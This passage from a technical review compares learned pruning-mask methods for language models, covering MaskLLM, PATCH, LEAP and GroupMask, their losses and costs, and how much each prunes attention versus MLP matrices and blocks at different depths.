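where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the language-modelling loss, the average prediction error on the training text. There is no budget penalty, because every pattern already keeps two weights out of four.

The second term rewards the mask for keeping large weights. Fang and colleagues added it because a matrix left with only small weights passes back small gradients, which slows the training of masks on earlier matrices. In their two-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the term lowered perplexity from 11.59 to 11.42.

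$\kappa$ rose from 100 to 500 over 2,000 steps. When $\kappa$ was 1, noise kept changing the mask throughout training, and at 100,000 the mask hardly changed. The initial scores also affected how well the trained mask performed. For LLaMA-2 7B, random scores led to a perplexity of 9.12. Scores that initially favoured patterns overlapping with a mask chosen by weight size led to 6.77, although that mask alone had a perplexity of 54.71. Starting from SparseGPT's mask gave 6.72, and starting from Wanda's gave 6.80. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.12, and SparseGPT with adjusted weights gave 10.42.

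### Two other ways to learn a 2:4 mask

Liu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *ProxSparse*, avoided sampling by letting the weights move during training. One penalty pushes each group of four weights towards the 2:4 pattern:

$$R(w) = |w_1w_2w_3| + |w_2w_3w_4| + |w_3w_4w_1| + |w_4w_1w_2|$$

The penalty is zero exactly when at most two of the four weights in a group are nonzero. For the weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), its slope is 0.20 for the third weight but only 0.04 for the first, so the smallest nonzero weight shrinks fastest. A fast solver applies this shrinkage to every group after each gradient step. A second penalty pulls the remaining weights back towards their original values. Finally, the method keeps the two largest weights in each group and restores their original values, so the output is again a mask over unchanged weights.

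Soft penalties worked much better than strictly enforcing both conditions at every step. On OpenLlama-7B-v2, perplexity was 9.91 with the penalties and 35.28 with strict enforcement. When the first penalty was too strong, the final mask was about 99.5% identical to the mask after a tenth of training. The second penalty was unnecessary, as perplexity was lowest with its strength set to zero.

ProxSparse needs only about 400 text samples, which probably explains its weaker results. In the comparison by Hourri and colleagues, its 2:4 mask gave LLaMA-2 7B a perplexity of 9.18, between MaskLLM's 6.78 and SparseGPT's 10.12. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B it did much worse, with a perplexity of 111, compared with 15 for MaskLLM and 72 for Wanda.

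MaskLLM's scores also take up a lot of memory. It needs 1.5 scores per weight for 2:4 sparsity, and 8.75 for a pattern that keeps four of every eight weights, which has 70 variants. *MaskPro* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one score per weight for any such pattern. For 2:4 sparsity, the four scores in a group define probabilities, and the method draws two different weights to keep, one after the other. It trains the scores with policy gradient, sampling hard masks and raising the probability of those that do well, so it doesn't need a smooth mask or backpropagation. Because billions of choices are drawn at once, the loss is a noisy measure of any single one, so *MaskPro* measures each loss relative to a reference and subtracts a moving average.

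### One score per tile

PATCH keeps MaskLLM's six scores per group and adds one score for each 128 × 128 tile, which decides whether the tile stays dense or takes its 2:4 pattern. If $T$ is the soft tile choice from a Gumbel-softmax over "dense" and "sparse", the full mask is

$$M = T + (1 - T)\odot M_{2:4}$$

A weight that its 2:4 pattern would remove has a mask value of 0.7 while its tile is 70% dense. After training, tiles with positive scores stay dense. The loss has three terms:

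$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1\left|\frac{\sum_i\lVert M_i\rVert_1}{\sum_i n_i} - \rho\right| - \lambda_2\,\frac{\sum_i\lVert M_i\odot W_i\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of weights in matrix $i$, and $\rho$ is the fraction of all weights to keep. The second term is the global budget. Hourri and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 7 for the small models, so each percentage point of excess density adds 0.07 to the loss, as much as a 7% rise in perplexity. The penalty for keeping a weight is the same in every matrix, as the earlier argument about equal marginal damage requires.

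The third term has a coefficient, $\lambda_2$, of 10 for the small models, so keeping another percentage point of the model's total squared weight lowers the loss by 0.1. By comparison, pruning Qwen-2.5 0.5B by 45% raised the logarithm of its perplexity on WikiText2 by only 0.19. The loss therefore somewhat discourages pruning matrices with large weights, even if those weights matter little for prediction. It also fails the rescaling test from the previous section.

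Training both sets of scores takes a lot of compute, so Hourri and colleagues froze the 2:4 patterns and trained only the tile scores for models with 7 billion or more parameters. They took the patterns from MaskLLM's published masks for LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. No such mask existed for LLaMA-2 13B, so they used SparseGPT patterns for that model. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B at 45% sparsity, joint training gave a perplexity of 14.57, frozen MaskLLM patterns 15.06, and frozen SparseGPT patterns 21.84. When the patterns are frozen, a tile that would be easy to prune with a better pattern may stay dense.

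This variant also has a $\lambda_2$ of 0.1, a hundredth of the value for the small models. Comparing PATCH's allocations in small and large models therefore also means comparing two training objectives.

### One score per weight

A method that can remove any weight can't assign a score to every valid pattern. A row of 4,096 weights has $\binom{4096}{2048}$ ways to lose half of them, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, therefore give each weight its own score $P_{ij}$ and its own keep-or-drop choice:

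$$M_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha P_{ij} + g_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The scale $\alpha$ rises from 25 to 350 and $\tau$ falls from 4 to 0.05. The printed formula uses one Gumbel sample, while the exact two-way version uses the difference of two. With only one sample, a weight with a score of zero would fall on the "keep" side 63% of the time instead of 50%. This bias matters less as $\alpha$ grows.

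The loss has the same three parts as PATCH's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert M_i\rVert_1 - \rho\right| - \lambda_2\sum_i\lVert M_i\odot W_i\rVert_1$$

The last term uses absolute values instead of squares. As printed, it sums over hundreds of millions of weights or more, which would make it far larger than the other two terms, so the code presumably averages it.

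Mozaffari and colleagues start from a Wanda mask, with positive scores for the weights that Wanda keeps and negative scores for the rest. They tested the parts of the method on what they label Qwen-2.5 0.5B, at 50% sparsity:

| Version | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.89 | 44.93% |
| Random start | 14.43 | 44.94% |
| Fixed scale | 14.03 | 44.44% |
| Fixed temperature | 13.99 | 44.52% |
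| No term for large weights | 13.56 | 42.87% |

The table seems to mix two models. Its unpruned "Qwen-2.5 0.5B" scores 24.95% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Hourri and colleagues measured 47.71% for that model and 24.95% for Gemma-3 1B, and the scores on the other tasks also match Gemma's. The Qwen scores appear under the label "LLaMA-3.2 3B", where the full method has a perplexity of 14.09 and an accuracy of 44.53%. The versions with a random start, a fixed scale or a fixed temperature score 32% to 34% on MMLU, which is closer to the model under the LLaMA label than to the 24% listed for the full method. If they are Qwen runs, the Wanda start and the two schedules made almost no difference. Dropping the term for large weights lowers accuracy whichever model was used.

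### Choices from a small network

*GroupMask* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) prunes groups of 1 × 256 weights, meaning 256 neighbouring inputs to one output. It trains a small recurrent network to output the scores for all the groups, instead of training a separate score for each one. The network's input is a fixed sequence of random vectors, one for each matrix, so training changes only the network's own weights. Training the group scores directly reduced average accuracy on LLaMA-2 7B from 49.6% to 40.3%.

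The method uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds each Gumbel-sigmoid value to 0 or 1 before running the model, then computes gradients as if the value had not been rounded. This makes a hardening schedule unnecessary, and the temperature stays at 0.4. Mozaffari and colleagues rejected the same estimator for LEAP because they considered it unstable in large models. The weak result without the small network suggests that the network makes the estimator workable here.

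The loss compares the pruned model with the unpruned one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_{\text{full}}(v\mid t)\,\log p_{\text{pruned}}(v\mid t) + \lambda\left|\log\frac{s}{s_{\text{target}}}\right|$$

The first term is a distillation loss. At each position $t$ in the text, it compares the two models' probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, whereas a language-modelling loss uses only the probability of the token that came next. The mask therefore preserves the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. The second term is the budget penalty, where $s$ is the fraction of weights removed and $\lambda$ is 16. Li and colleagues compute it from the rounded mask, so a half-open mask cannot satisfy it. The loss has no term favouring large weights, which makes GroupMask's allocation easier to interpret than PATCH's or LEAP's.

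They also tested whether free allocation helps by applying the budget penalty to each matrix separately, which forced every matrix to 50%. On LLaMA-2 7B, the uniform version had a perplexity of 10.02 and an average accuracy of 45.5%, compared with 8.30 and 49.6% under the global budget. The masks were trained on WikiText-2, and the perplexity test comes from the same collection, which makes both perplexities look better but should not affect the comparison much.

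### How far each pattern lets the allocation vary

The pattern limits the pruning rates before training starts. The number of choices below is for LLaMA-2 7B, even if the study pruned a different model.

| Method | One choice covers | Choices | Possible pruning rate of a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskLLM, ProxSparse, MaskPro | four weights | 1.6 billion | exactly 50% |
| PATCH | a 128 × 128 tile, plus the 2:4 patterns inside it | 395,264 tiles | 0% to 50% |
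| GroupMask | 1 × 256 weights | 25.3 million | 0% to 100% |
| LEAP | one weight | 6.5 billion | 0% to 100% |

A uniform 2:4 mask gives no information on allocation, only on which weights matter within a group of four.

PATCH can show differences in sparsity between matrices, but it can prune at most 50% of any matrix, so the possible differences shrink as the overall pruning rate approaches 50%. To prune LLaMA-2 7B by 45%, it has to make 90% of the weights' tiles sparse, leaving 10% dense. Attention holds 33% of the weights, so it would still lose 35% of them if it contained every dense tile. The MLP would still lose 42.5% of its weights if it contained every dense tile. At 50%, the method reduces to uniform 2:4 sparsity, as Li and colleagues note. At 25%, attention could lose anywhere from 0% to 50% of its weights, so masks at lower pruning rates are more informative.

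Hourri and colleagues say their method could prune more weights if each tile chose among more patterns. A 1:4 pattern, which keeps one weight in four, would allow pruning rates of up to 75%. They haven't tested this, partly because current NVIDIA chips accelerate only the 2:4 pattern.

LEAP and GroupMask have no such ceiling. To remove half of LLaMA-2 7B's weights, they could in principle remove all of the attention weights and 25% of the MLP weights, or none of the attention weights and 75% of the MLP weights. With GroupMask, about 40% of the model's weights are in matrices that lose more than half of their weights.

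However, a method may not explore all the masks its pattern allows. LEAP starts from a Wanda mask that prunes every matrix at the same rate, and Mozaffari and colleagues describe the search from there as local. This could partly explain why LEAP's pruning rates are nearly equal across blocks. PATCH depends less on its starting point. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B at 45% sparsity, five ways of initializing the tile scores gave perplexities between 14.48 and 14.80.

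### What training a mask costs

MaskLLM and LEAP train for the same number of steps as PATCH, with the same number of text samples per step. LEAP and PATCH each use 2.1 billion tokens. GroupMask trains for 40,000 steps, and each step uses one sample of up to 2,048 tokens. Its total is at most 82 million tokens, about 4% of the number LEAP and PATCH use.

| Method | Model | GPU-hours | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
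| MaskLLM | 7B | 1,280 | A100 |
| MaskLLM | 13B | 2,304 | A100 |
| PATCH, tiles and patterns | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 18 | H100 |
| PATCH, tiles only | LLaMA-2 7B | 84 | H100 |
| PATCH, tiles only | LLaMA-2 13B | 160 | H100 |
| LEAP | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 22.7 | H100 |
| LEAP | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 276 | H100 |
| GroupMask | LLaMA-2 7B | 3.7 | B200 |

The GPUs are from three generations, so the hours are not directly comparable. PATCH's 84 hours for LLaMA-2 7B also leave out the time needed to produce the MaskLLM patterns that it reuses. Mozaffari and colleagues attribute part of LEAP's advantage over MaskLLM to its use of fewer scores, one per weight instead of 1.5, and to a simpler calculation for each.

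A learned mask keeps improving with more training text long after it outperforms masks chosen by scoring rules. Fang and colleagues found that on LLaMA-2 7B, MaskLLM slightly beat SparseGPT after only five training steps, or 1,280 samples, and its perplexity was still falling at 512,000 samples. SparseGPT stopped improving at about 256 samples.

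## Masks over tiles in models of about one billion parameters or fewer

PATCH keeps each 128 × 128 tile whole or prunes it to the 2:4 pattern, and its mask can prune some parts of the model more than others. Hourri and colleagues trained PATCH masks on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, LLaMA-3.2 1B and Gemma-3 1B at overall pruning rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. They concluded that the MLP is redundant and attention is sensitive. Some of their results follow from the sizes of the matrices, while others reflect real properties of the models.

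### Which matrices lost weights

Hourri and colleagues plotted the pruning rate of each matrix in every block. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, most of the pruning was in the MLP's up, gate and down matrices. Within attention, the masks never pruned K or V. They pruned Q the most, and pruned O moderately at the higher overall pruning rates. Gemma-3 1B and LLaMA-3.2 1B showed the same order, with K and V dense or nearly dense.

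Q and O have the same number of weights in all three models, so size can't explain why Q lost more weights than O. The gap between Q and K is also consistent with QK-Wanda's lighter pruning of K in Llama-2-70B. All these models use grouped-query attention, which is a likely reason K and V stayed dense.

### How much the masks could choose

A Qwen-2.5 0.5B block has 910 tiles: 798 in the MLP, 49 each in Q and O, and 7 each in K and V. At 45% sparsity, nine tenths of the tiles must be sparse, or 819 per block on average. Making every MLP tile sparse gives only 44% sparsity, so on average at least 21 attention tiles per block must be sparse too. Even if every attention tile were sparse, an average of 707 of the 798 MLP tiles in each block would still have to be sparse.

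The same arithmetic gives the range of pruning rates that each overall rate allows for the MLP:

| Model | MLP's share of weights | MLP rate possible at 25% | At 35% | At 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 88% | 21–29% | 33–40% | 44–50% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 89% | 22–28% | 33–39% | 44–50% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 83% | 20–30% | 32–42% | 44–50% |

In every run, most of the removed weights had to come from the MLP. Even at 25%, the MLP would supply at least 75% of the removed weights in Qwen and 66% in LLaMA, whichever weights the mask selected. Its share of the cut is therefore not evidence of redundancy here.

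Attention's pruning rate is more informative, because attention is small enough for its rate to vary widely. At overall pruning rates of 25% and 35%, attention could have lost between none and half of its weights. The masks kept K and V whole and pruned O noticeably only at the higher rates, so they did favor pruning the MLP. At 45% the split was more constrained, because attention had to lose at least 9% of its weights in Qwen, 5% in Gemma and 21% in LLaMA.

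The 45% masks are the hardest test for K and V. Only one tile in ten could stay whole, and some of those tiles were in K and V. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, keeping both matrices whole takes 128 of the 371 whole tiles per block, about a third, although K and V hold only 3.4% of the block's weights.

### Seven tiles of keys

In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the seven tiles of K are stacked in one column, and each spans both key heads. The mask therefore can't prune one key head and spare the other, and a decision about one tile affects all 14 query heads. The smallest cut the mask can make in K is a single sparse tile, which removes 7% of the matrix.

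The model has 24 blocks, according to the copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, so K accounts for 168 of the mask's 21,840 decisions. The mask pruned none of the K tiles, which is unlikely to be chance. Still, this shows only that pruning a K tile to 2:4 harms the model more than pruning the MLP tiles that the mask pruned instead. K could contain many dispensable weights that are scattered too widely for a tile to capture.

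Results for Wanda suggest that it does. Hourri and colleagues also pruned the three models with Wanda, choosing weights individually. At Wanda's usual uniform rate, a 25% cut takes a quarter of K and V too. Average accuracy over eight tasks was as follows:

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, single weights, 25% | PATCH, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 46.00% | 45.70% | 42.39% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 47.70% | 46.50% | 43.81% |
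| Gemma-3 1B | 47.01% | 46.56% | 44.07% |

This pattern removed a quarter of the K and V weights, along with a quarter of all the others, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. So K and V stay dense in PATCH's masks because of the 2:4 tile as well as the model.

The two methods rank differently on perplexity. At 25%, PATCH had the lower perplexity on Qwen (13.47 against 13.70) and on Gemma (11.17 against 15.14). Gemma's perplexity under PATCH was below the unpruned model's 11.67, although its accuracy had dropped by three points. The mask probably adapted the model to the kind of text used in both training and testing, so perplexity understates the damage to Gemma.

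Smaller tiles give the mask finer control over K. In Qwen, K has only seven tiles at 128 × 128 but 7,168 at 4 × 4. Hourri and colleagues tried tile sizes from 128 down to 4, keeping the training settings they had tuned for 128. Perplexity hardly changed at the 45% rate, from 14.57 to 14.55, but fell from 13.47 to 13.11 at 25%, where the mask has more freedom to use the finer tiles.

If the entries of K and V are larger than average, the term for large weights in PATCH's loss may also help keep those matrices dense, even where prediction doesn't require it.

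### Pruning by depth

In all three models, most of the removed weights came from the middle blocks, and the last blocks lost far less. The first blocks also lost less in some models. This pattern comes largely from the MLP matrices, which hold most of each block's weights.

The 50% ceiling also limits this comparison. At 45% sparsity, the tiles left whole add up to 2.4 of Qwen's 24 blocks. Sparing the last few blocks uses up much of that allowance, so the middle blocks must be pruned to nearly 50%. Hourri and colleagues infer that the middle blocks contain more redundancy. The masks support this insofar as pruning the middle did less damage than pruning the end, but at 45% they don't show which middle blocks are more redundant than others.

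Two formulas for setting pruning rates by depth gave much flatter results. OWL, by Lu Yin and colleagues, prunes a block less if it has more outliers. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, used no text at all and looked only at the weights. For each matrix $W$ they computed the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues and the largest $k$ form the tail, the tail's exponent is

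$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\mu_i/\mu_{k+1})}$$

For example, if the three largest eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, $\alpha$ is 1.72. If the three largest are 2, 1.5 and 1.2 and the next is still 1, $\alpha$ is 3.34. A low $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, in which a few directions dominate. Theory and earlier experiments link heavy tails to better-trained matrices, since a matrix of random numbers has no such directions. AlphaPruning averages $\alpha$ over the matrices of a block and prunes more weights from blocks with a higher average.

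Both rules greatly reduce perplexity at high sparsity. At 70% sparsity on LLaMA-7B, with Wanda choosing the weights, perplexity was 85.77 with equal rates, 24.57 with OWL and 23.86 with AlphaPruning. Lu and colleagues also tried setting the rates from the overall size of the weights. One such measure, the spectral norm, gave 246.84, worse than equal rates. This matches the earlier finding that scale is a poor guide to where to remove weights.

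Hourri and colleagues tried 20 settings of each rule and kept the one with the lowest perplexity under Wanda pruning. OWL's rates were nearly flat across depth, and AlphaPruning's varied only slightly in the middle blocks. OWL's rates were flat partly because one of its settings caps how far a block's rate may differ from the overall rate, and the largest cap they tried was 10 percentage points. Both rules also give every matrix in a block the same rate, so neither can prune attention less than the MLP within a block.

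Lu and colleagues found that AlphaPruning did worse when each matrix had its own rate, and Hourri and colleagues confirmed this for OWL. Yet PATCH, which also sets a rate for each matrix, does better than equal rates. The most likely explanation is that differences between matrices matter, but neither outliers nor eigenvalues predict them well.

The rules also differ from PATCH in how they treat the last blocks. In LLaMA-7B, $\alpha$ is higher in the late blocks than in the early ones, so AlphaPruning prunes the late blocks more, while PATCH's masks prune the last blocks least. These results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that the methods don't consistently find the late blocks redundant.

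Heavy-tailed matrices are closer to low rank, so low-rank approximation should compress them more. In the AlphaPruning paper, Lu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B and found that compressing heavier-tailed matrices more worked better than compressing them less. The blocks that are most redundant in the low-rank sense are therefore the ones that AlphaPruning prunes least.

### Free allocation against equal rates

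To measure the benefit of free allocation, Hourri and colleagues trained PATCH on Qwen-2.5 0.5B with a separate budget for each layer. By "layer" they seem to mean a weight matrix. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 12.08.

| Weights removed | Same rate for every layer | One global budget |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15.17 | 14.57 |
| 35% | 14.48 | 13.84 |
| 25% | 13.95 | 13.47 |

The global budget at 45% sparsity did almost as well as equal rates at 35%, and the global budget at 35% beat equal rates at 25%. Free allocation therefore allowed about ten percentage points more sparsity for similar damage. It reduced the damage, measured by log perplexity, by 18% at 45% sparsity and by about 25% at the two lower rates. The smaller gain at 45% is expected given the ceiling.

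MaskLLM, which removes 50% of the weights, has a perplexity of 15.22 on this model. Removing 45% at equal rates left a tenth of the tiles whole but lowered perplexity by only 0.05. Choosing freely which tiles to leave whole lowered it by 0.65 relative to MaskLLM, so nearly all the benefit of keeping some tiles whole at this rate came from choosing which ones to keep.

These comparisons show that equal rates are a poor allocation, but not which part of PATCH's pattern produced the gain, since the global budget changed the rates of attention, the MLP and the individual blocks at once.

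### Pruning nothing but the MLP

If the MLP were simply the redundant part of the model, a fixed rule that prunes every MLP matrix to 2:4 and leaves attention unpruned could replace the learned allocation. Mozaffari uses this rule elsewhere in his thesis because pruning every matrix to 2:4 can make the model too inaccurate to be useful.

Hourri and colleagues compared the rule with PATCH, using MaskLLM's masks for the MLP matrices. The rows for MaskLLM on all matrices are from their main comparison.

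| Model | Method | Weights removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | MaskLLM, all matrices | 50% | 15.22 | 39.33% |
| | MaskLLM, MLP only | 44% | 14.54 | 39.34% |
| | PATCH | 45% | 14.57 | 40.29% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | MaskLLM, all matrices | 50% | 12.93 | 41.04% |
| | MaskLLM, MLP only | 41% | 12.13 | 41.36% |
| | PATCH | 45% | 12.23 | 42.08% |
| Gemma-3 1B | MaskLLM, all matrices | 50% | 12.82 | 41.84% |
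| | MaskLLM, MLP only | 45% | 12.10 | 42.39% |
| | PATCH | 45% | 11.96 | 42.80% |

The rule came within 0.15 of PATCH's perplexity on all three models. PATCH was 0.4 to 1.0 points more accurate, even though it removed more weights from LLaMA. The comparison also puts the rule at a disadvantage, because MaskLLM trained its MLP masks in a model whose attention matrices were sparse too. Masks trained with dense attention might do better.

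For a sparsity target of about 35%, Hourri and colleagues also left the last five blocks dense in Qwen and Gemma, and the last three in LLaMA, to imitate PATCH's pattern over depth by hand. On Qwen this gave a perplexity of 13.92, against 13.84 for PATCH and 14.48 for equal rates, so two crude rules recovered most of the perplexity gain from free allocation. On LLaMA the rules gave a lower perplexity than PATCH (11.39 at 34% sparsity against 11.67 at 35%), but PATCH was slightly more accurate (42.72% against 42.45%).

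The LLaMA result is a reason to trust the learned pattern less. PATCH could have chosen nearly the same allocation as the hand-made rule and achieved lower perplexity. Either training stopped short of the best allocation, or the best allocation for its training text differs from the best one for WikiText2. In both cases, small differences in PATCH's pruning rates are weak evidence about the model.

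With SparseGPT's masks, the MLP-only rule was much worse, with a perplexity of 24.79 on Qwen. Which weights a method removed in each group of four therefore mattered far more than whether it also pruned some attention tiles. The difference in masks also confounds the comparison for larger models, where Hourri and colleagues tested the rule only with SparseGPT masks. On LLaMA-3.1 8B at 35% sparsity, the rule had a perplexity of 10.30 and PATCH had 7.89, but PATCH used MaskLLM's better patterns.

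Subtracting the damage of the MLP-only cut from the damage of the 2:4 cut on all matrices also gives a rough estimate of the damage from pruning attention. If attention and MLP weights were equally dispensable, attention's share of the damage would match its share of the weights.

| Model | Attention's share of weights | Share of perplexity damage, SparseGPT | Same, MaskLLM | Share of accuracy loss, SparseGPT | Same, MaskLLM |
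|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 12% | 35% | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 17% | 38% | 18% | 26% | 5% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 11% | 24% | 62% | 35% | 11% |

The perplexity columns use logarithms. Gemma's 62% is unreliable because its perplexity barely rose under MaskLLM, so even a small change is a large fraction of the rise. The split also attributes to attention any extra damage caused by both sublayers being sparse at once.

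With SparseGPT's masks, attention looks two to three times as fragile as its size would suggest on most of these measures. Much of that fragility disappears with MaskLLM's learned masks. In LLaMA, attention's share of the perplexity damage is about the same as its share of the weights. In Qwen, pruning half of all attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.01 points. This supports the earlier point that part of a model can look fragile because a scoring rule removed the wrong weights from it.

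The MLP-only rule works well in these models mostly because the MLP holds 83% to 89% of the weights, so removing attention weights adds little to a large cut. The rule's success isn't good evidence that an average MLP weight is more dispensable than an average attention weight. The averages also hide a difference within attention, where PATCH's masks could remove tiles from Q that they could not remove from K and V.

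## Masks over groups, single weights, heads and neurons

PATCH can prune at most half of any matrix, so its masks cannot show that a matrix is almost entirely redundant. GroupMask, LEAP and a method that removes whole attention heads and MLP neurons don't have this limit. On LLaMA-2 7B, GroupMask pruned attention more than the MLP, and Q and K most of all, which is nearly the reverse of what PATCH's masks showed in the small models.

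### GroupMask's allocation in LLaMA-2 7B

Li and colleagues set a global budget of 50%, and the final mask kept 49.98% of the weights. It kept 36.6% of the attention weights and 56.6% of the MLP weights. Most of the removed weights still came from the MLP because it is about twice as large as attention. In an average block, the mask removed 42.5 million of the 67.1 million attention weights and 58.7 million of the 135.3 million MLP weights.

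| Part | Share of all weights | Pruning rate | Share of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 33% | 63% | 42% |
| Q and K | 17% | at least 77% | at least 26% |
| MLP | 67% | 43% | 58% |
| Gate and up | 45% | 49% | 44% |
| Down | 22% | 32% | 14% |

Relative to its size, the MLP lost less than its share. Its pruning rate was 0.87 times the average, and attention's was 1.27 times.

The rows for single matrices follow from other figures that Li and colleagues give. The down projection holds 30.5% of all the kept weights but only 22.3% of the original ones, so it must have kept about 68% of its own. That leaves about 51% for gate and up. Within attention, V kept about 2.2 times as much as Q or K, and O kept the most. All four matrices have the same size and kept 36.6% on average. If Q and K each kept a fraction $q$, then V kept $2.2q$ and O kept

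$$4 \times 0.366 - 2q - 2.2q = 1.464 - 4.2q$$

O can keep a larger fraction of its weights than V only if $q$, the fraction kept in Q and K, is below 0.23. So Q and K lost at least 77% of their weights, V lost at least half, and O lost at most half. The mask therefore removed no larger a share of O than of gate and up, and most of the difference between the attention and MLP sublayers comes from Q and K.

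One reason may be that a head can still add something to the hidden state without Q and K weights, but not without V or O weights. If its query weights are all zero, every attention score is zero, softmax gives every visible token the same coefficient, and the head adds a plain average of the value vectors.

This result conflicts with PATCH's masks for the small models, mainly on K. PATCH never pruned K in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where seven query heads share each key head, while GroupMask removed most of K from LLaMA-2 7B, where every query head has its own key head. Under both methods, Q can lose more than O.

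### Matched pairs and deep blocks

The masks kept nearly the same fraction of Q as of K in each of the 32 blocks. The two fractions had a correlation of 0.994 across blocks and differed by less than five percentage points, and the same was true of gate and up. The outputs of the two matrices in each pair are multiplied together, so weights in one matrix are useless without the corresponding weights in the other.

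The correlation is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because any two matrices that both shrink towards the end of the model will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The small gap between the Q and K fractions is more informative, because K and V are also the same size but their fractions differ by a factor of 2.2. Matching rates also don't show that the surviving Q and K groups belong to the same heads, though Xia and colleagues did find such a head-by-head match in the sparse models they trained from scratch.

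The allocation changes with depth. In blocks 3 to 17, attention and the MLP kept comparable fractions. In blocks 22 to 31, Q and K kept only about 8% of their groups, while the down projection kept more than 53%. That 8% is roughly as many weights as in 2.6 of a block's 32 heads. Li and colleagues connect the low fractions in Q and K to studies that deleted whole attention sublayers from the deeper part of a model with little loss.

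Q and K were also pruned outside the deep blocks. If they kept at most 23% of their weights over the whole model and 8% in the last ten blocks, they kept at most 30% on average in the first 22. V and O must have stayed much denser than Q and K in blocks 3 to 17 for attention to match the MLP's density there.

Li and colleagues also found that matrix type accounts for about half of the variation in kept fractions across all 224 matrices, and depth for about a third. Rules such as OWL, which set one rate for each block, can reproduce only the part that comes from depth.

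### GroupMask under equal rates

When Li and colleagues pruned every matrix by 50%, perplexity was 10.02, compared with 8.30 under free allocation. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.12, so free allocation made the increase in log perplexity 28% smaller. PATCH's free allocation made it 18% to 25% smaller on Qwen-2.5 0.5B. GroupMask plausibly gains more because it can prune Q and K far beyond PATCH's limit, but the models also differ.

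The free mask was more accurate than the equal-rate mask on five of six tasks. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the equal-rate mask scored 62.2% and the free mask 58.8%. This is probably not a real advantage, because several badly damaged models in the same paper also score 62.2% on BoolQ and several others score 37.8%. Those two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one group of models answered yes to every question and the other answered no.

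Even the better mask lowered average accuracy from 70.4% to 49.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 26.1%, about what guessing would give. The same model pruned uniformly to 50% with Wanda, which removes single weights, had a perplexity of only 6.92 in the runs by Gao and colleagues. The harm from pruning in coarse groups outweighed the benefit of allocating sparsity freely.

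There is also little sign of groups that the model can lose without damage. With 32 × 32 groups, perplexity was 7.32 at 30% sparsity, 8.25 at 40% and 9.37 at 50%. Log perplexity rose by 0.36 over the first 30 points of sparsity and by 0.12 to 0.13 over each further 10 points, so the damage per removed weight was about constant. If the model had many groups it didn't need, log perplexity would have risen much less over the first 30 points.

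A disagreement about 2:4 sparsity and similar patterns prompted the comparison with equal pruning rates. Liu and colleagues had reported that varying the pruning rate across layers helps less under such patterns. This could be because unequal rates have little value with any regular pattern, or because the fixed local ratio stops them from working. GroupMask's gain favours the second explanation, since its pattern is regular but has no fixed local ratio.

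The test is indirect, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and colleagues took their unequal rates from formulas such as OWL and applied them to whole blocks, while GroupMask learned a rate for every matrix. Because two things changed at once, Li and colleagues suggest trying formula-based rates with the group pattern to separate them. In PATCH, whose tiles use the 2:4 pattern, learned rates still beat equal ones, so the source of the rates probably matters.

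They name other limits too. They compared free and equal allocation only on LLaMA-2 7B, and they tested sparsity only up to 50% and models only up to 14 billion parameters. GroupMask had the highest average accuracy on all five of their models when they trained the masks on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, but on only two of the five when they used WikiText-2.

The narrow range of models matters more for the allocation, which Li and colleagues chart for only one model. They also trained masks for LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and their appendices give accuracy scores for all four. LLaMA-3 8B's allocation would have been the most useful addition, because its K and V matrices are much smaller.

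### Near-equal blocks in LEAP

LEAP decides separately whether to keep each weight, so its masks have more freedom than GroupMask's. Even so, Mozaffari and colleagues found that the fraction of weights kept barely varied from block to block in their four smaller models, at both 50% and 60% sparsity. The first and last blocks deviated slightly from the others.

Mozaffari and colleagues conclude that equal rates for all blocks are a reasonable default in this range. They leave open whether this holds at higher sparsity, in larger models, or when the weights are trained along with the mask.

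Their chart does not break the blocks down by matrix, so it doesn't show whether attention or the MLP is more redundant. A block in LLaMA-3.2 1B can lose half its weights by losing 60% of the MLP and none of its attention weights, or by losing 40% of the MLP and all of its attention weights. Both would look the same in a chart of whole blocks. In GroupMask's result for LLaMA-2 7B, the type of matrix accounted for more of the variation than depth did.

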